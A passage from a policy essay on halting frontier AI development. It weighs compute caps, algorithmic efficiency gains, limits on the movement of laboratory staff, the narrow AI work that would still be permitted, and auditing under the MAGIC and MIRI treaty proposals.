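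A model of that kind would be roughly as capable as a good one from 2025, which is far from superintelligence. The limit would weaken every year unless somebody lowered it. It could also weaken suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress.

The threefold estimate comes from years when compute budgets were growing fast, so progress might slow under a cap. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The sole laboratory might even do this work itself. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could look for ways to get the same ability from smaller opaque models, because these would be easier to keep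 within bounds. They admit that if the techniques leaked, others could use them to make the largest models much more capable.

The importance of limiting staff movement depends on what each person knows. Knowing how to keep a giant cluster running is nearly useless without one, but someone who knows how to get the same result with a hundredth of the compute could help a project too small for inspectors to notice. A laboratory could reserve its longest waiting periods for departing staff who know such methods and leave cluster operators unrestricted.

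As compute needs fall, Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute limit, which would bring more ordinary work under control. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Mainly for these reasons, they would ban the research as well. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, especially if they were exploring a different approach to AI. Chip controls give governments some years in which limits on staff matter little, but neither proposal shows that chip controls could replace those limits for the decades a halt might last.

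### The AI work that would continue

Neither proposal would stop most AI work. MAGIC would leave companies free to build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud. The MIRI draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and robots for specific tasks, and lets people keep using existing models. The engineers who do this work would still use the everyday skills of frontier training, such as preparing data, spreading training over many chips and working out why a run failed.

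One difficulty with the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented is that reactors and conventional explosives keep related skills in use. For AI, the work permitted outside the sole laboratory would be much closer to the banned work. Results from small models usually carry over to larger ones, as the Tülu 3 team found, so engineers who could train only small models would still learn much of what training a large one requires. But the judgement needed for the largest runs would fade among them.

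Far more people would also have these skills than worked as American weapons designers. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have some basic technical knowledge. A laboratory could not hire them all, and a government could interview only a small share.

Permitted work helps control by giving former staff, and people the laboratory never hired, a lawful way to earn a living. The Moscow centre tried to do this for weapons scientists but had to fund the projects itself, whereas companies would pay AI researchers to work on medical scans. A broad reading of MAGIC's ban on "similar AI projects" would close these jobs to the people who most need a reason to stay within the rules, but a narrow reading would let them take their newest methods to companies that could use them.

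Under the online version of the MIRI treaty, the head of the new agency could also widen the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. A company working on medical scans might have to stop a project overnight, and some of its staff might look for a country that would let them finish it.

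Scher and colleagues would place auditors in the organisations whose work is hardest to tell from banned research. The consultants of 1946 pointed out that inspectors have to know the field as well as the people they inspect do. The auditors would therefore come from the same small group of researchers. They would see the methods of several organisations and eventually leave with that knowledge.
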